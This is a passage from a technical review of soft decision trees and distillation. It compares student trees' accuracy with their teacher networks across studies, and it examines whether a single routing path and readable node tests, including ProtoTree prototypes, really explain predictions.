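Where distillation worked best, the students were also much smaller than the ordinary trees, with 202 nodes instead of 630 on the contraceptive data and 2,286 instead of 7,869 on the census data. The likely reason is that the labels are noisy. Even a forest predicts contraceptive choice correctly only 55% of the time, so people with similar records often make different choices. The ordinary tree kept splitting until a leaf was pure or had at most five examples, so it fitted much of this noise, which the forest's probabilities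 smooth out. Pruning the ordinary tree might have achieved part of the same gain without a teacher.

The results may also slightly overstate the student's accuracy. Bai and colleagues tried several mixtures of true labels and teacher probabilities on each data set and picked the best, but they describe no separate validation data for that choice. One mixture was the true labels alone, which gives the ordinary tree, so if they chose by test accuracy, the student could hardly look worse than that tree.

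Comparing Liu and colleagues' depth-8 trees with Frosst and Hinton's shows roughly how much soft targets and soft trees each help on MNIST. Soft targets added 1.2 points of accuracy to the hard tree and 2.3 to the soft one. Moving from the hard tree to the soft one added far more, 14.4 points without distillation and 15.5 with it. This larger gain combines the effects of soft routing, oblique splits and training all the nodes together, which the comparison cannot separate. Oblique splits probably account for much of the gain on images, where a single pixel carries little information.

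A soft tree is not always more accurate than a hard tree, even after distillation. On Letter, Frosst and Hinton's distilled soft tree reached 81.0%, while Bai and colleagues' ordinary hard tree reached 85.65% without a teacher. The two studies may have split the data differently, and the hard tree had about 2,750 nodes against the soft tree's 1,023. But each feature in Letter is already a meaningful measurement of a character's shape, which suits a hard tree's tests of one feature at a time.

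### Why the tree stays behind

Each node in Frosst and Hinton's tree computes one weighted sum of the raw input, which cannot detect many simple patterns. Suppose two digits differ only in whether two particular pixels match, meaning that both have ink or neither does. No choice of two weights and a threshold separates the matching cases from the others. A network can separate them with two hidden units and an output that combines them. A tree has to test the first pixel at one node and the second at both of its children. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* attributes the weak results of such trees to the limited power of the perceptron, a unit that applies a single weighted sum. Bai and colleagues give a similar explanation for the gap in their own results, arguing that a decision tree cannot learn the spatial relationships between raw pixels.

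The example also shows a second disadvantage of the tree, which needed two copies of the test for the second pixel because what a node learns in one branch is not available in any other. If the right answer depends on a combination of eight yes-or-no properties of an image, a network can compute each property once and then combine them. A tree that tests them in order needs one node for the first property, two for the second, four for the third and so on, up to 128 for the eighth. The eight distinct tests therefore take 255 filters, as many as a tree of depth 8 contains.

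Those copies learn from less data at each deeper level of the tree. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each of the 128 lowest nodes in a balanced tree of depth 8 learns 784 weights and a constant from the equivalent of about 470 images. The labels-only results in *Soft Decision Tree* are consistent with such a shortage, since going from depth 5 to depth 7 added 96 filters but raised accuracy by only 0.23 points.

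Soft targets ease the shortage of data but not the other two handicaps. An experiment could show how much each matters. If a teacher labelled a practically unlimited supply of new images, as Frosst and Hinton propose, a tree of fixed depth would no longer lack data. Any remaining gap in accuracy would then come from the form of the tree.

Changing the leaves can raise accuracy by more than distillation does. Bertsimas and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution at each leaf with a linear classifier applied to the image. Without a teacher, their soft trees with ordinary oblique splits averaged 97.64% on MNIST at depth 4 and 98.27% at depth 8. The depth-8 result would close 80% of the gap between Frosst and Hinton's labels-only tree and their teacher network. The leaves probably don't account for the whole improvement, because Bertsimas and colleagues also tried 100 combinations of training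 settings, and their trees average over all the leaves, which can be slightly more accurate than using the most probable one.

Putting a linear classifier at each leaf makes the tree more accurate but harder to read. Frosst and Hinton's tree stores 2,560 probabilities in its 256 fixed leaves. With linear classifiers, those leaves would hold about two million numbers.

### Photographs

Handwritten digits are centred, grey and fairly uniform, which suits a fixed filter. Wan and colleagues say that methods like Frosst and Hinton's "perform poorly" on standard image classification, and that researchers have evaluated them mainly on MNIST and small data sets with few features. Their main comparison of accuracy on photographs doesn't include such a tree, however. The closest test is by Bertsimas and colleagues, who trained soft trees from scratch on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10. The table gives their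 best model of each type and Wan and colleagues' figure for a plain ResNet18.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Hard tree (CART) | 30.46% |
| Random forest | 43.03% |
| Soft tree, weighted sums of pixels | 53.29% |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of hard trees | 55.41% |
| Soft tree, convolutional layer in each node | 68.64% |
| ResNet18 | 94.97% |

The soft tree with weighted sums beats the single hard tree by 23 points but falls nearly 42 points short of the network. Bertsimas and colleagues did not use distillation, so a teacher might improve their trees. A gain of 2 or 3 points, like those on MNIST and Letter, would leave a gap of about 40 points.

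Making the trees deeper helps little. Going from depth 4 (15 tests) to depth 10 (1,023 tests) raised the average accuracy of the trees with weighted sums from 47.2% to 52.8%. Putting a small convolutional layer in each node gave 58.1% with only 15 tests. Better features therefore helped more than extra tests. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 requires features built up over several layers, not just one.

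Their other results show that the gap depends more on the task than on whether the images are photographs. Soft trees with weighted sums distinguished men from women in photographs of faces with 95.67% accuracy, and adding convolution raised this to 97.00%. Faces fill the frame in much the same way in each picture, so filters can use the positions of the eyes and mouth, whereas a dog in CIFAR-10 can face either way and stand anywhere. The number of classes also matters. When Bertsimas and colleagues trained a separate convolutional tree to tell each CIFAR-10 class from the rest, the trees did considerably better, although cats and birds remained hard to identify.

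Wan and colleagues' experiments with hard trees give further evidence that the missing features are the main problem on CIFAR-10. They trained a hard oblique tree, whose nodes also used weighted sums, on the features that ResNet18 had learned. It reached 94.33% accuracy, only 0.6 points below the network. The gap was much larger on datasets with more classes. The same method reached 38.67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.92% for the network, and 15.63% on TinyImageNet, compared with 64.13%. Wan and colleagues argue that with 100 or 200 classes there are fewer examples of each, and a tree trained greedily on them overfits.

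Their own trees, which take their structure from the network's last layer, avoid this. On ImageNet, one reached 76.60% accuracy, compared with 77.23% for the network it came from. But like the 2015 forest on ImageNet, these trees still use the network underneath, so their small loss is weak evidence of how accurate trees would be without the network.

### Students in 2026

Recent studies also find gaps on non-image data. In bridge maintenance, for instance, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* reports 90.35% for a soft tree and 97.80% for a network. Two other papers from 2026 test distillation into students that share some of soft trees' difficulties.

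*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, by Suh and Jha, uses a student made of logical operations. The student turns each measurement into a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient's enzyme level is above 40, and combines the answers in pairs with operators such as AND and OR. The last layer counts the votes for each class. During training, smooth functions replace the operators and connections so that gradient descent can adjust them. After training, discrete choices replace the smooth functions. Gradients shrink as they pass back through many smooth layers, as they also do in deep soft trees. Suh and Jha expected soft targets to help by strengthening the gradients at the output, where they start.

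Suh and Jha tested this on 20 tabular data sets, with a small neural network as the teacher and four versions of distillation. The first version searched for the best student design and distillation settings together, and the second kept the design fixed and tried 25 combinations of settings. The third used the teacher only while training the operators, and the fourth only while training the connections. Suh and Jha measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class. Averaging their results over the 20 data sets gives the following.

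| Model | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher network | 85.5% |
| Logic network, no distillation | 76.9% |
| Distilled, joint search | 77.1% |
| Distilled, fixed design | 77.9% |
| Distilled, operators only | 76.4% |
| Distilled, connections only | 76.9% |

None of the four versions improves the average by as much as one point, and the best closes 11% of the gap. The larger gains that the paper highlights, of up to 15.55 points, come from picking the best version for each data set after seeing the test results. Doing that for all 20 data sets would raise the mean to 79.9%, but a user could not know in advance which version to pick. Suh and Jha also found no consistent pattern in which distillation settings worked best.

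The shortfall also varies widely between data sets. On Letter, the best distilled logic network reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for its teacher. On the pancreatic cancer data set, the gap was 27 points. On the stroke data set, all four versions of distillation made the student worse. On the heart disease and eye movement data sets, the best student beat its teacher by 2 to 3 points. Suh and Jha suggest that soft targets reduced overfitting there, though picking the best of several students would also produce an occasional win.

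Distillation may be more useful for saving time. On a large set of census records, finding a good logic network by an ordinary search took about 13 hours and gave 82.64% accuracy. Using a teacher and an arbitrary design took about three hours and gave 82.60%. The teacher's accuracy was 85.50%.

The smallest losses in these studies come from students that contain many trees. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) used teachers that were large networks trained on many tables and able to make predictions for a new one without retraining. Their main students were boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, with up to 300 hard trees of at most six levels each. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it.

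On 16 medical data sets with two classes, student ensembles built with LightGBM reached between 98.8% and 99.6% of their teachers' AUC. Those percentages overstate the effect of distillation. One teacher averaged 0.870 and its student 0.862 (99.1%). The same kind of ensemble, trained on labels alone with untuned settings, averaged 0.853 (98%). Distillation closed about half of the gap between that ensemble and the teacher, much as it did for Frosst and Hinton on MNIST.

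Tanna and colleagues also distilled the same teachers into small neural networks, which kept only about 90% of the teachers' AUC and did worse than simple models trained on labels. So on small tables of medical data, trees made better students than networks did. But these tree-based students don't provide the easily explained predictions that Frosst and Hinton wanted, because explaining one prediction can mean tracing a patient's data through 300 trees.

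## Whether one path accounts for the prediction

A soft tree is supposed to make up for its lower accuracy by providing an explanation, which consists of the tests on the path from the root to one leaf. This explanation is faithful only if the path determines the output. That is always true in a hard tree, but a soft tree gives every leaf some probability, so whether one path determines the output depends on how the tree makes its prediction and how close its routing probabilities are to 0 or 1.

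### A tree with three answers

In an invented example, a tree of depth 2 chooses between classes A, B and C. The root sends an input right with probability 0.6. The left child splits the probability it receives 0.9 to 0.1, and the right child splits its share 0.52 to 0.48.

| Leaf | Path probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left, left) | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (left, right) | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
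| 3 (right, left) | 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 (right, right) | 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Averaged prediction | | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.424 |

The most probable leaf is leaf 1, which predicts A. The greedy path goes right at the root and ends at leaf 3, which predicts B. The averaged prediction is C. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes the greedy path's failure to reach the most probable leaf as a tendency to get caught in local optima.

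If the tree predicts by averaging, the path to leaf 1 does not explain its answer, C, because leaf 1 gives C a probability of zero. Leaf 4 supplies 61% of the probability of C, leaf 3 supplies 29% and leaf 2 supplies the rest. The greedy path also explains little, since it leads to a leaf that gives B the highest probability.

A simple condition rules out such failures. Let $P$ be the path probability of a leaf and $m$ the gap between the probabilities of its two likeliest classes. The other leaves hold $1-P$ of the input between them, and at worst they put all of it on a rival class. The averaged prediction must therefore match the leaf's whenever $Pm > 1-P$, or

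$$P > \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

A leaf that assigns all its probability to one class must receive more than half of the input to guarantee that its prediction matches the whole tree's. A leaf with a gap of 0.2, such as leaf 3, must receive more than 83%. The two predictions often match below these thresholds too, because other leaves may predict the same class.

### Predicting from one leaf

Both Frosst and Hinton and Pace and colleagues avoid the mismatch by predicting from the most probable leaf. In the example, the model then answers A, and the path to leaf 1 leads to that answer. Frosst and Hinton write that averaging does "marginally" better, but they give no figure for the accuracy lost.

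At depth 8, the explanation consists of eight of the tree's 255 filters. These give the leaf's path probability but, as with the earlier tree for digits, don't always show that no other leaf has a higher one. If the probability is above one half, no other leaf's can be higher. Otherwise the reader needs some filters from other branches, though rarely all of them. A leaf can't have a higher path probability than a node above it, so the reader can ignore everything below a node whose path probability is lower than the chosen leaf's. The path probabilities at each level add up to 1, so if the chosen leaf has 0.2, at most five nodes per level can have 0.2 or more. Over the eight levels of filters, that makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 × 5 = 32.

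On the greedy path, by contrast, each turn depends only on the filter at that node. The eight filters on the path therefore fully account for a greedy prediction, even when the path doesn't end at the most probable leaf.

A list of filters also omits how close the leaves' probabilities were. Leaf 1 has a probability of 0.36, and leaf 3 has 0.312. If the root's probability of going right rose from 0.60 to 0.64, leaf 3 would become the more probable leaf and the prediction would change from A to B. The explanation for A doesn't show this, because Frosst and Hinton list a yes-or-no decision for each filter, so a turn at 0.52 looks the same as one at 0.99. Leaf 1's own distribution doesn't show it either, since it gives A a probability of 1 although the leaf received only 36% of the input.

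Leaving out the second most probable leaf matters even when it predicts the same class as the first. One leaf might receive 7s with a crossbar and another 7s without. Both leaves would classify a 7 with a faint crossbar correctly, but a single path shows only one of two nearly equal reasons for the prediction. Printing the routing probabilities and the second leaf would fix most of this problem and give the reader little extra to read.

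### How certain routing becomes

All these problems shrink as routing probabilities approach 0 or 1. Kontschieder and colleagues plotted the outputs of all the split nodes in their 2015 ImageNet forest, for all the validation images, after 100, 500 and 1,000 epochs. After 100 epochs, many nodes still gave intermediate probabilities. By 1,000, the outputs were concentrated near 0 and 1, and they concluded that each image reaches only a small subset of the leaves with reasonably high probability.

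The leaves' predictions also became more concentrated during training. Kontschieder and colleagues sampled 1,024 leaves from each tree and found that their average entropy fell. Entropy is highest, at about 9.96 bits, when a leaf gives all 1,000 classes equal probability. Lower entropy generally means a larger gap $m$, so a leaf needs a smaller share of the input to determine the averaged prediction.

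But the plots count every node equally for every image. In a tree of depth 15, an image's greedy path passes through 15 of the 32,767 split nodes, so over 99.9% of the plotted outputs come from nodes off that path. Most of those nodes barely affect the prediction for that image, even if their outputs are close to 0 or 1. A better plot would weight each output by the probability that the image reaches that node.

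Routing probabilities multiply along a path, so even slight uncertainty at each node can make a deep leaf's path probability low. The table shows a leaf's path probability when every node on the path gives the same probability to the branch leading to it.

| Routing probability at each node | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
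| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

If each of the 15 nodes on a path gives the chosen branch a probability of 0.95, a histogram of those probabilities would look reassuring, yet the chosen leaf receives less than half of the input. It may still receive far more than any other leaf. A leaf whose path differs only at the last node gets 0.024. In a deep tree, many small contributions that together outweigh the chosen leaf are a greater danger than a single leaf with nearly as much weight.

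Kontschieder and colleagues kept averaging over all the leaves and report no accuracy for a single path. Using one path per tree still wouldn't make their model easy to explain, since 30 trees of depth 15 would involve 450 tests.

Zhu, Farivar and Shoaran (2020) tested a single path in *ResOT*. They wanted classifiers small enough for a chip in a brain implant, where every extra calculation uses power. On MNIST, the split outputs of their soft oblique tree were mostly close to 0 or 1. Following the greedy path used 3.8 times fewer parameters than averaging and did not reduce accuracy. A tree of depth 7 reached 95.06% accuracy with the greedy path alone, slightly more than Frosst and Hinton's tree of depth 8 achieved without a teacher. Zhu and colleagues trained on the averaged loss, so a tree can learn nearly hard routing without the leaf-by-leaf loss.

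### One path against the average

Tanno and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in 2019, when they measured the error of their adaptive neural trees with both methods. Their "single-path" prediction follows the greedy path, and their "multi-path" prediction is the average. The table gives some of the results, including some for trees without transformers, the layers that change the data between nodes.

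| Tree | Error of the average | Error of the greedy path |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, most accurate design | 0.64% | 0.69% |
| MNIST, smallest design | 1.62% | 1.68% |
| CIFAR-10, largest design | 8.31% | 8.32% |
| MNIST, most accurate design, no transformers | 3.18% | 4.19% |
| MNIST, smallest design, no transformers | 5.70% | 6.96% |
| CIFAR-10, largest design, no transformers | 39.29% | 40.33% |

For single trees with transformers, using only the greedy path lowers accuracy by at most 0.06 points. Tanno and colleagues attribute this small loss to the routers' confidence. Training all the parts together at the end pushed the routing probabilities closer to 0 and 1, and in one case left a leaf with an average path probability of 0.09%.

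In Tanno and colleagues' best MNIST tree, the leaves had specialised and the path did decide the answer. Predicting from the least probable leaf raised the tree's error from 0.69% to 86.18%. This rules out the possibility that one path matched the average only because all the leaves gave much the same answer.

Without transformers, the greedy path is worse by 1.0 to 1.4 points in five of the six designs. In the sixth, on MNIST, the reported error is a point lower with the greedy path. These trees route the raw image, which makes them closer to Frosst and Hinton's than the full versions are, so a loss of about a point is the best available guide to what "marginally" might mean. The guide is rough because these trees have linear classifiers at their leaves, and because Frosst and Hinton use the most probable leaf rather than the greedy path.

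Predicting a quantity is harder with a single path. On a task of estimating the forces in a robot arm's joints, squared error rose 11%, from 1.38 to 1.54, when the greedy path replaced the average over leaves. The average can change smoothly with the input, while the greedy path's prediction jumps from one leaf's estimate to the next.

As with a teacher and its student, similar accuracy doesn't prove that the greedy path and the averaged prediction agree on individual inputs. The share of images on which they differ can be as high as the sum of their errors. That sum is 1.33% for the best MNIST tree, so the two must agree on nearly all images. It is almost 80% for the CIFAR-10 tree without transformers, so a one-point gap in accuracy is weak evidence that the greedy path accounts for the averaged prediction.

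### What sharpens routing, and what it costs

The most direct way to sharpen routing is to lower the temperature $T$ of the sigmoid, which is the same as raising Frosst and Hinton's $\beta = 1/T$. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) tests this on artificial data with two features and four classes, using a soft tree with 63 inner nodes. It compares the soft tree's accuracy with that of the frozen tree, which follows the greedy path.

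| Temperature during training | Soft tree | Greedy path | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% | 19.85 |
| 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% | 7.25 |
| 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% | 1.50 |
| Falling from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% | 0.05 |
| Falling from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% | 0.05 |

At a fixed temperature of 1, the soft tree is accurate, but the greedy path is 7 percentage points less accurate. A fixed temperature of 0.01 nearly closes the gap but lowers the soft tree's accuracy by 13 percentage points. Lowering the temperature gradually, much as Mao and Cao sharpen their splits in stages, avoids this trade-off. The schedule multiplies $T$ by the same factor at each stage, so $T$ is 0.1 halfway through the schedule from 1 to 0.01. The final accuracy gap is one test example out of 2,000. Starting at too high a temperature still does harm, because at 100 the nodes barely distinguish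 between inputs.

Designers can instead penalise indecision directly by adding the entropy of each node's routing probability $p$ to the loss:

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This penalty is largest at an even split and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. Its slope with respect to the node's score $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, so minimizing it pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. Early in training, a score may have the wrong sign, and the gradient that could correct it shrinks as the node becomes certain. A node can also reduce the penalty by sending every input to the same side, which Frosst and Hinton's balance penalty would counteract.

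Replacing the sigmoid with a different curve can make routing exactly hard for many inputs. *The Tree Ensemble Layer* (2020) uses a "smooth-step" function, which is 0 for scores below $-\gamma/2$, 1 for scores above $\gamma/2$, and an S-shaped curve in between. A branch with probability 0 contributes nothing, so both the program and a reader can skip it. The paper counts how many of the 1,024 leaves in a tree of depth 10 each example can still reach, which is more informative than a histogram of split outputs. If $\gamma$ is very small, however, many nodes have a gradient of exactly zero for a given example, so that example can't correct them.

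Training with a single leaf from the start has the same problem. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) studies trees with a small regression model at each leaf. If only the chosen leaf produces the output, the nodes get no useful gradient, as in any hard tree. Panda and colleagues therefore first combine the outputs of several top-ranked leaves, then reduce the number to one during training. On most of their regression benchmarks, the resulting hard trees were more accurate than those trained with TAO, a strong method that adjusts a hard oblique tree one level at a time.

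*DecisioNet* (Gottlieb and Werman, 2022) divides an image network into branches and adds random noise to each routing score during training. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it flips a decision with a score of 0.1 about 46% of the time but one with a score of 3 only about once in 740. This pushes training toward large scores. In a random half of cases, the node also rounds its output to 0 or 1. At test time there is no noise and every node rounds, so a single path computes the whole prediction. The drawback is a biased gradient, as with GradTree's straight-through operator.

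Sharper routing reduces the number of undecided inputs but can't remove them all while the routing stays continuous, because any input close enough to a node's boundary has a routing probability near one half. These borderline cases are often the ones people want explained.

### When one path is enough

One path accounts for the prediction when the model uses only that path, as in a hard tree or a soft tree that predicts greedily. If the model predicts from the most probable leaf, the path accounts for the choice of leaf when that leaf receives more than half of the input's probability. If the model averages over leaves, authors have to show that the path alone gives the same answer as the average.

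*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) does not show whether one path accounts for the prediction. It treats explicit paths as part of its trees' interpretability, but the trees average over all their leaves, with a fixed temperature of 1. The paper measures how far each node relies on a few features but gives no figures for routing certainty or the accuracy of a single path. The bridge-maintenance paper's 7-point loss came from a tree with the same temperature and as many inner nodes as this paper's tree for digits, but the data differ, so the loss here could be smaller or larger.

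These trees average raw scores, which also breaks the rule that a leaf decides the answer if its prediction is certain and it receives over half of the input. Suppose 90% of an input reaches a leaf with scores of 2 for A and 0 for B, and 10% reaches a leaf with scores of 0 and 30. The averages are 1.8 for A and 3.0 for B, so the tree predicts B, although only 10% of the input reached the leaf that favors it. The paper's penalty applies only to the weights at inner nodes and doesn't prevent such extreme leaf scores.

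Authors should report how often the single path and the full model predict the same class on held-out inputs. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* reports 99.9% agreement for the most probable leaf and 98.7% for the greedy path. For trees that average class probabilities, authors should also report how often the chosen leaf receives more than half of the routing probability. Otherwise, high agreement could mean only that many leaves favour the same class, in which case the displayed path is just one of several reasons for the prediction.

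## Whether a person can read what a node tests

Even when one path accounts for a prediction, it explains little if the reader can't tell what its nodes test. How readable a node is depends largely on its input, which may be a few physical measurements, the pixels of an image, or features that a deep network has computed.

### Four measurements

CartPole is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Each decision uses four numbers: the cart's position $s_0$ and velocity $s_1$, and the pole's angle $s_2$ and angular velocity $s_3$. Marton and colleagues print a hard tree and a soft tree for this task. The root of the hard tree tests whether $s_3$ is at most −0.800. The root of the soft tree computes

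$$\sigma(-1.14\,s_0 - 0.30\,s_1 + 0.94\,s_2 + 0.11\,s_3 + 0.99).$$

Suppose the cart is at 0.5 and moving at 0.2, while the pole leans by 0.05 radians and turns at −1.0. The hard test takes one comparison, and the answer is yes. The soft node's score is −0.57 − 0.06 + 0.05 − 0.11 + 0.99 = 0.30, so one branch gets a weight of 57% and the other 43%.

A patient reader can work out what the soft node does, but the weights alone are misleading. If the tree uses the raw measurements, position can change the score far more than angle, even though their weights are similar in size (−1.14 and 0.94). An attempt ends once the cart is 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans by about 12 degrees (0.21 radians), so position can change the score by up to 2.7 and angle by only 0.2. The node therefore mostly tests how far to the right the cart is. With the other three measurements at zero, it splits evenly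 when the cart is at 0.87, and the probability falls gradually from 0.98 at the left end of the track to 0.15 at the right end.

The printed soft tree has 15 such nodes, with 75 numbers in total. Marton and colleagues had reduced it to depth 4 to draw it, and the version they evaluated had depth 7, with up to 127 such nodes. Their hard tree is not small either, with 59 nodes, 29 of them tests, but a reader can check each test at a glance.

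Silva and colleagues ran a user study on the same task in 2020. They gave 15 participants a hardened tree, a hardened rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a neural network with weights simplified for easier arithmetic. With each aid, participants predicted what the program would do in five situations, then rated how understandable and usable the aid was. The tree and the list were both rated significantly higher than the network and took significantly less time to use (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The tree had the larger advantage in ratings and the list in speed. The order of completion times was very consistent across participants, with a test statistic of 26, where 30 would mean the order was identical for all 15. Silva and colleagues don't report how many of the predictions were correct.

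The participants never saw the soft trees that the hardened ones came from, but after the questionnaire Silva and colleagues showed them the full network. They consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it. That network had no hidden layer or activation functions, so it only computed weighted sums of the four measurements, much as a soft node does. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that even four weights per sum can discourage people.

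Hard trees don't suit every reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees with written explanations in a study of 231 people. Overall, participants predicted a program's actions better with a tree than with text, but they rated one of the text versions as more useful. Participants with little computer science experience also predicted better with that text than with the tree.

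*ReShap* (2026) asks 50 people to predict the moves of a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The study uses a tree because if-then rules are the clearest of the available explanations. Participants see only this model, so the study can measure how well they follow it, but not whether they would follow another kind of model less well.

### Filters on digits and on photographs

Frosst and Hinton could read their filters as pictures because MNIST digits look much alike and are centred on a blank background, so a given pixel means nearly the same thing in every image. If ink at one pixel closes the gap in one 3, it probably does so in most 3s, and a person can describe the weight at that pixel as a test for a closed gap.

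In photographs, the subject's brightness can vary as much as its position. Let $x$ be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and reverse its brightness so that each value becomes $1 - x_j$. The score of a filter then changes from $w \cdot x + b$ to

$$w \cdot (1 - x) + b = \sum_j w_j + b - w \cdot x .$$

If the weights add up to zero and $b = 0$, inverting an image's brightness changes the sign of the score but not its size. A black dog on snow and a white dog in the same pose on asphalt would then take opposite branches. A filter for photographs can still be displayed as a picture, perhaps with a recognisable outline, but the outline would not describe everything the node treats alike. The MNIST trees therefore do not show that people could read a tree trained on the pixels of photographs.

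Smoother filters are easier to look at. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, reproduces one of Frosst and Hinton's filters and one from a soft tree that classifies small greyscale pictures of clothes. The clothes tree's filters can be made smoother by adding a training penalty that takes the layout of the pixels into account. The penalty changes the weights themselves, so the smoother picture still shows what the node computes. But the clothes are centred on a plain background, so these results don't show whether the method would work on photographs.

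### Saliency maps for learned features

A node in a neural decision forest tests an output of a network, so its weights cannot be drawn on the image. Li and Cheng (2019), in *Visualizing the Decision-making Process in Deep Neural Decision Forest*, tried to show which pixels affect each routing decision. They computed the slope of a node's routing probability $p_i(x)$ with respect to every pixel and drew the result as an image called a decision saliency map. A pixel stands out if changing it slightly would change the routing.

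Li and Cheng trained trees of depth 9, which reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and up to 93.4% on CIFAR-10. For sample test images, they followed the most probable path and drew a map for each node along it, highlighting the pixels that affected the routing. The subject of the photograph usually affected the routing more than the background did. In some examples, the highlighted pixels varied a lot from node to node, which they interpret as the network using different regions of the image as it determines the route. In another example, the tree misclassified a dog as a bird when its routing was uncertain.

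If $f_i(x)$ is the network output that the node tests, each map is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = p_i(1-p_i)\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x} .$$

For one of Frosst and Hinton's nodes, $f_i$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, so $\partial f_i/\partial x$ is the filter itself, multiplied by $\beta$. The map has the same pattern for every image, so one picture describes the node completely. With a deep network, the pattern changes from image to image. The map for one dog doesn't show what the same node would respond to in the next, so a reader can't work out the node's test from any collection of maps.

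The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is also a problem because it is close to zero when a node is nearly certain, so a confident decision produces a faint map even if it depends heavily on the highlighted pixels. Each map also shows only a location. If a bird's wing lights up, the node may be responding to the wing's colour, its outline or the texture of its feathers. Li and Cheng did not check their maps by altering the highlighted regions, or test whether people could use the maps to predict the routing.

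Wan and colleagues point out that saliency maps usually highlight the main object whether the prediction is right or wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how this affects people by showing participants bird photographs with a network's prediction and a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting the regions that support a prediction. Participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. These heatmaps explain a whole classification rather than one node's routing decision, but a heatmap for a single node would leave its reader with the same problem.

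### ProtoTree: an image patch at every node

ProtoTree, proposed by Nauta and colleagues, best addresses these difficulties. Each node stores a prototype, shown to the reader as a small patch of a training photograph, and tests whether any part of the new image resembles it. In their example, the model classifies a bird as a Scarlet Tanager after detecting a red chest and a black wing, but no black stripe near the eye.

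An image first passes through the convolutional layers of ResNet50, a standard image network. The output is a 7 by 7 grid of 49 vectors, each describing one part of the image with 256 numbers for birds or 128 for cars. The prototype $v_i$ of node $i$ is a vector of the same length. The node computes its distance to all 49 vectors $z_j(x)$, keeps the smallest, and turns it into a routing probability:

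$$p_i(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\min_j \lVert z_j(x) - v_i \rVert\Bigr).$$

At a distance of 0, the probability of going right is 1, which means the part is present. The probability falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.69 and to 0.05 at a distance of 3. Because the node uses the smallest distance, the part can be anywhere in the image, which removes the filter's dependence on position. The prototypes and the network are trained together by gradient descent on the averaged prediction, while the leaves are updated with a version of Kontschieder and colleagues' method.

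After training, nearly all the leaves either predict one class or spread their probability almost evenly over all of them. An even leaf adds the same amount to every class, so it cannot affect which class gets the highest probability. Nauta and colleagues remove every leaf whose largest class probability is at most 0.01, which is twice the even share for 200 classes. If this removes all the leaves below a node, they also remove the node and its parent, which no longer has two branches to choose between. This cuts a depth-9 tree for birds from 511 prototypes to about 202, and a depth-11 tree for cars from 2,047 to about 195. Accuracy falls by about 0.01 points in both cases.

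After training, a prototype is still a list of numbers that need not match any real image. Nauta and colleagues therefore replace each one with the nearest vector from a training photograph and display the corresponding patch. They only consider photographs of classes that the node's branches can lead to. The replacement hardly affects accuracy because the prototypes were already close to real patches, at an average distance of 0.002 for birds and 0.0005 for cars. The node then uses exactly the vector behind the displayed patch, so the picture shows the image patch that the model uses for its test.

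Nauta and colleagues tested the method on 200 bird species and 196 car types. They compared it with ProtoPNet, an earlier model that learns ten prototypes per class and adds up their similarity scores.

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes | Accuracy on cars | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 86.1% | 1,960 |
| One ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
| Five ProtoTrees, averaged | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |
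| Best network without prototypes | 87.5% | none | 93.8% | none |

A single ProtoTree is 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network on birds and 7.2 points less accurate on cars. Averaging five trees closes most of the gap, but the reader then has to follow five paths. The lead over ProtoPNet may be partly due to the underlying networks, since ProtoPNet's figures come from the smaller ResNet34, and the ProtoTree for birds started from a network trained on photographs of plants and animals.

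A finished ProtoTree can predict from a single path with almost no loss of accuracy. Using only the most probable leaf changes accuracy by at most 0.01 points on either data set, and following the greedy path lowers it by 0.13 points on birds and 0.15 on cars. The average path has 8.3 prototypes for birds and 8.6 for cars. ProtoTree thus meets the condition that one path should account for the prediction, but whether people understand the prototypes on that path remains an open question.

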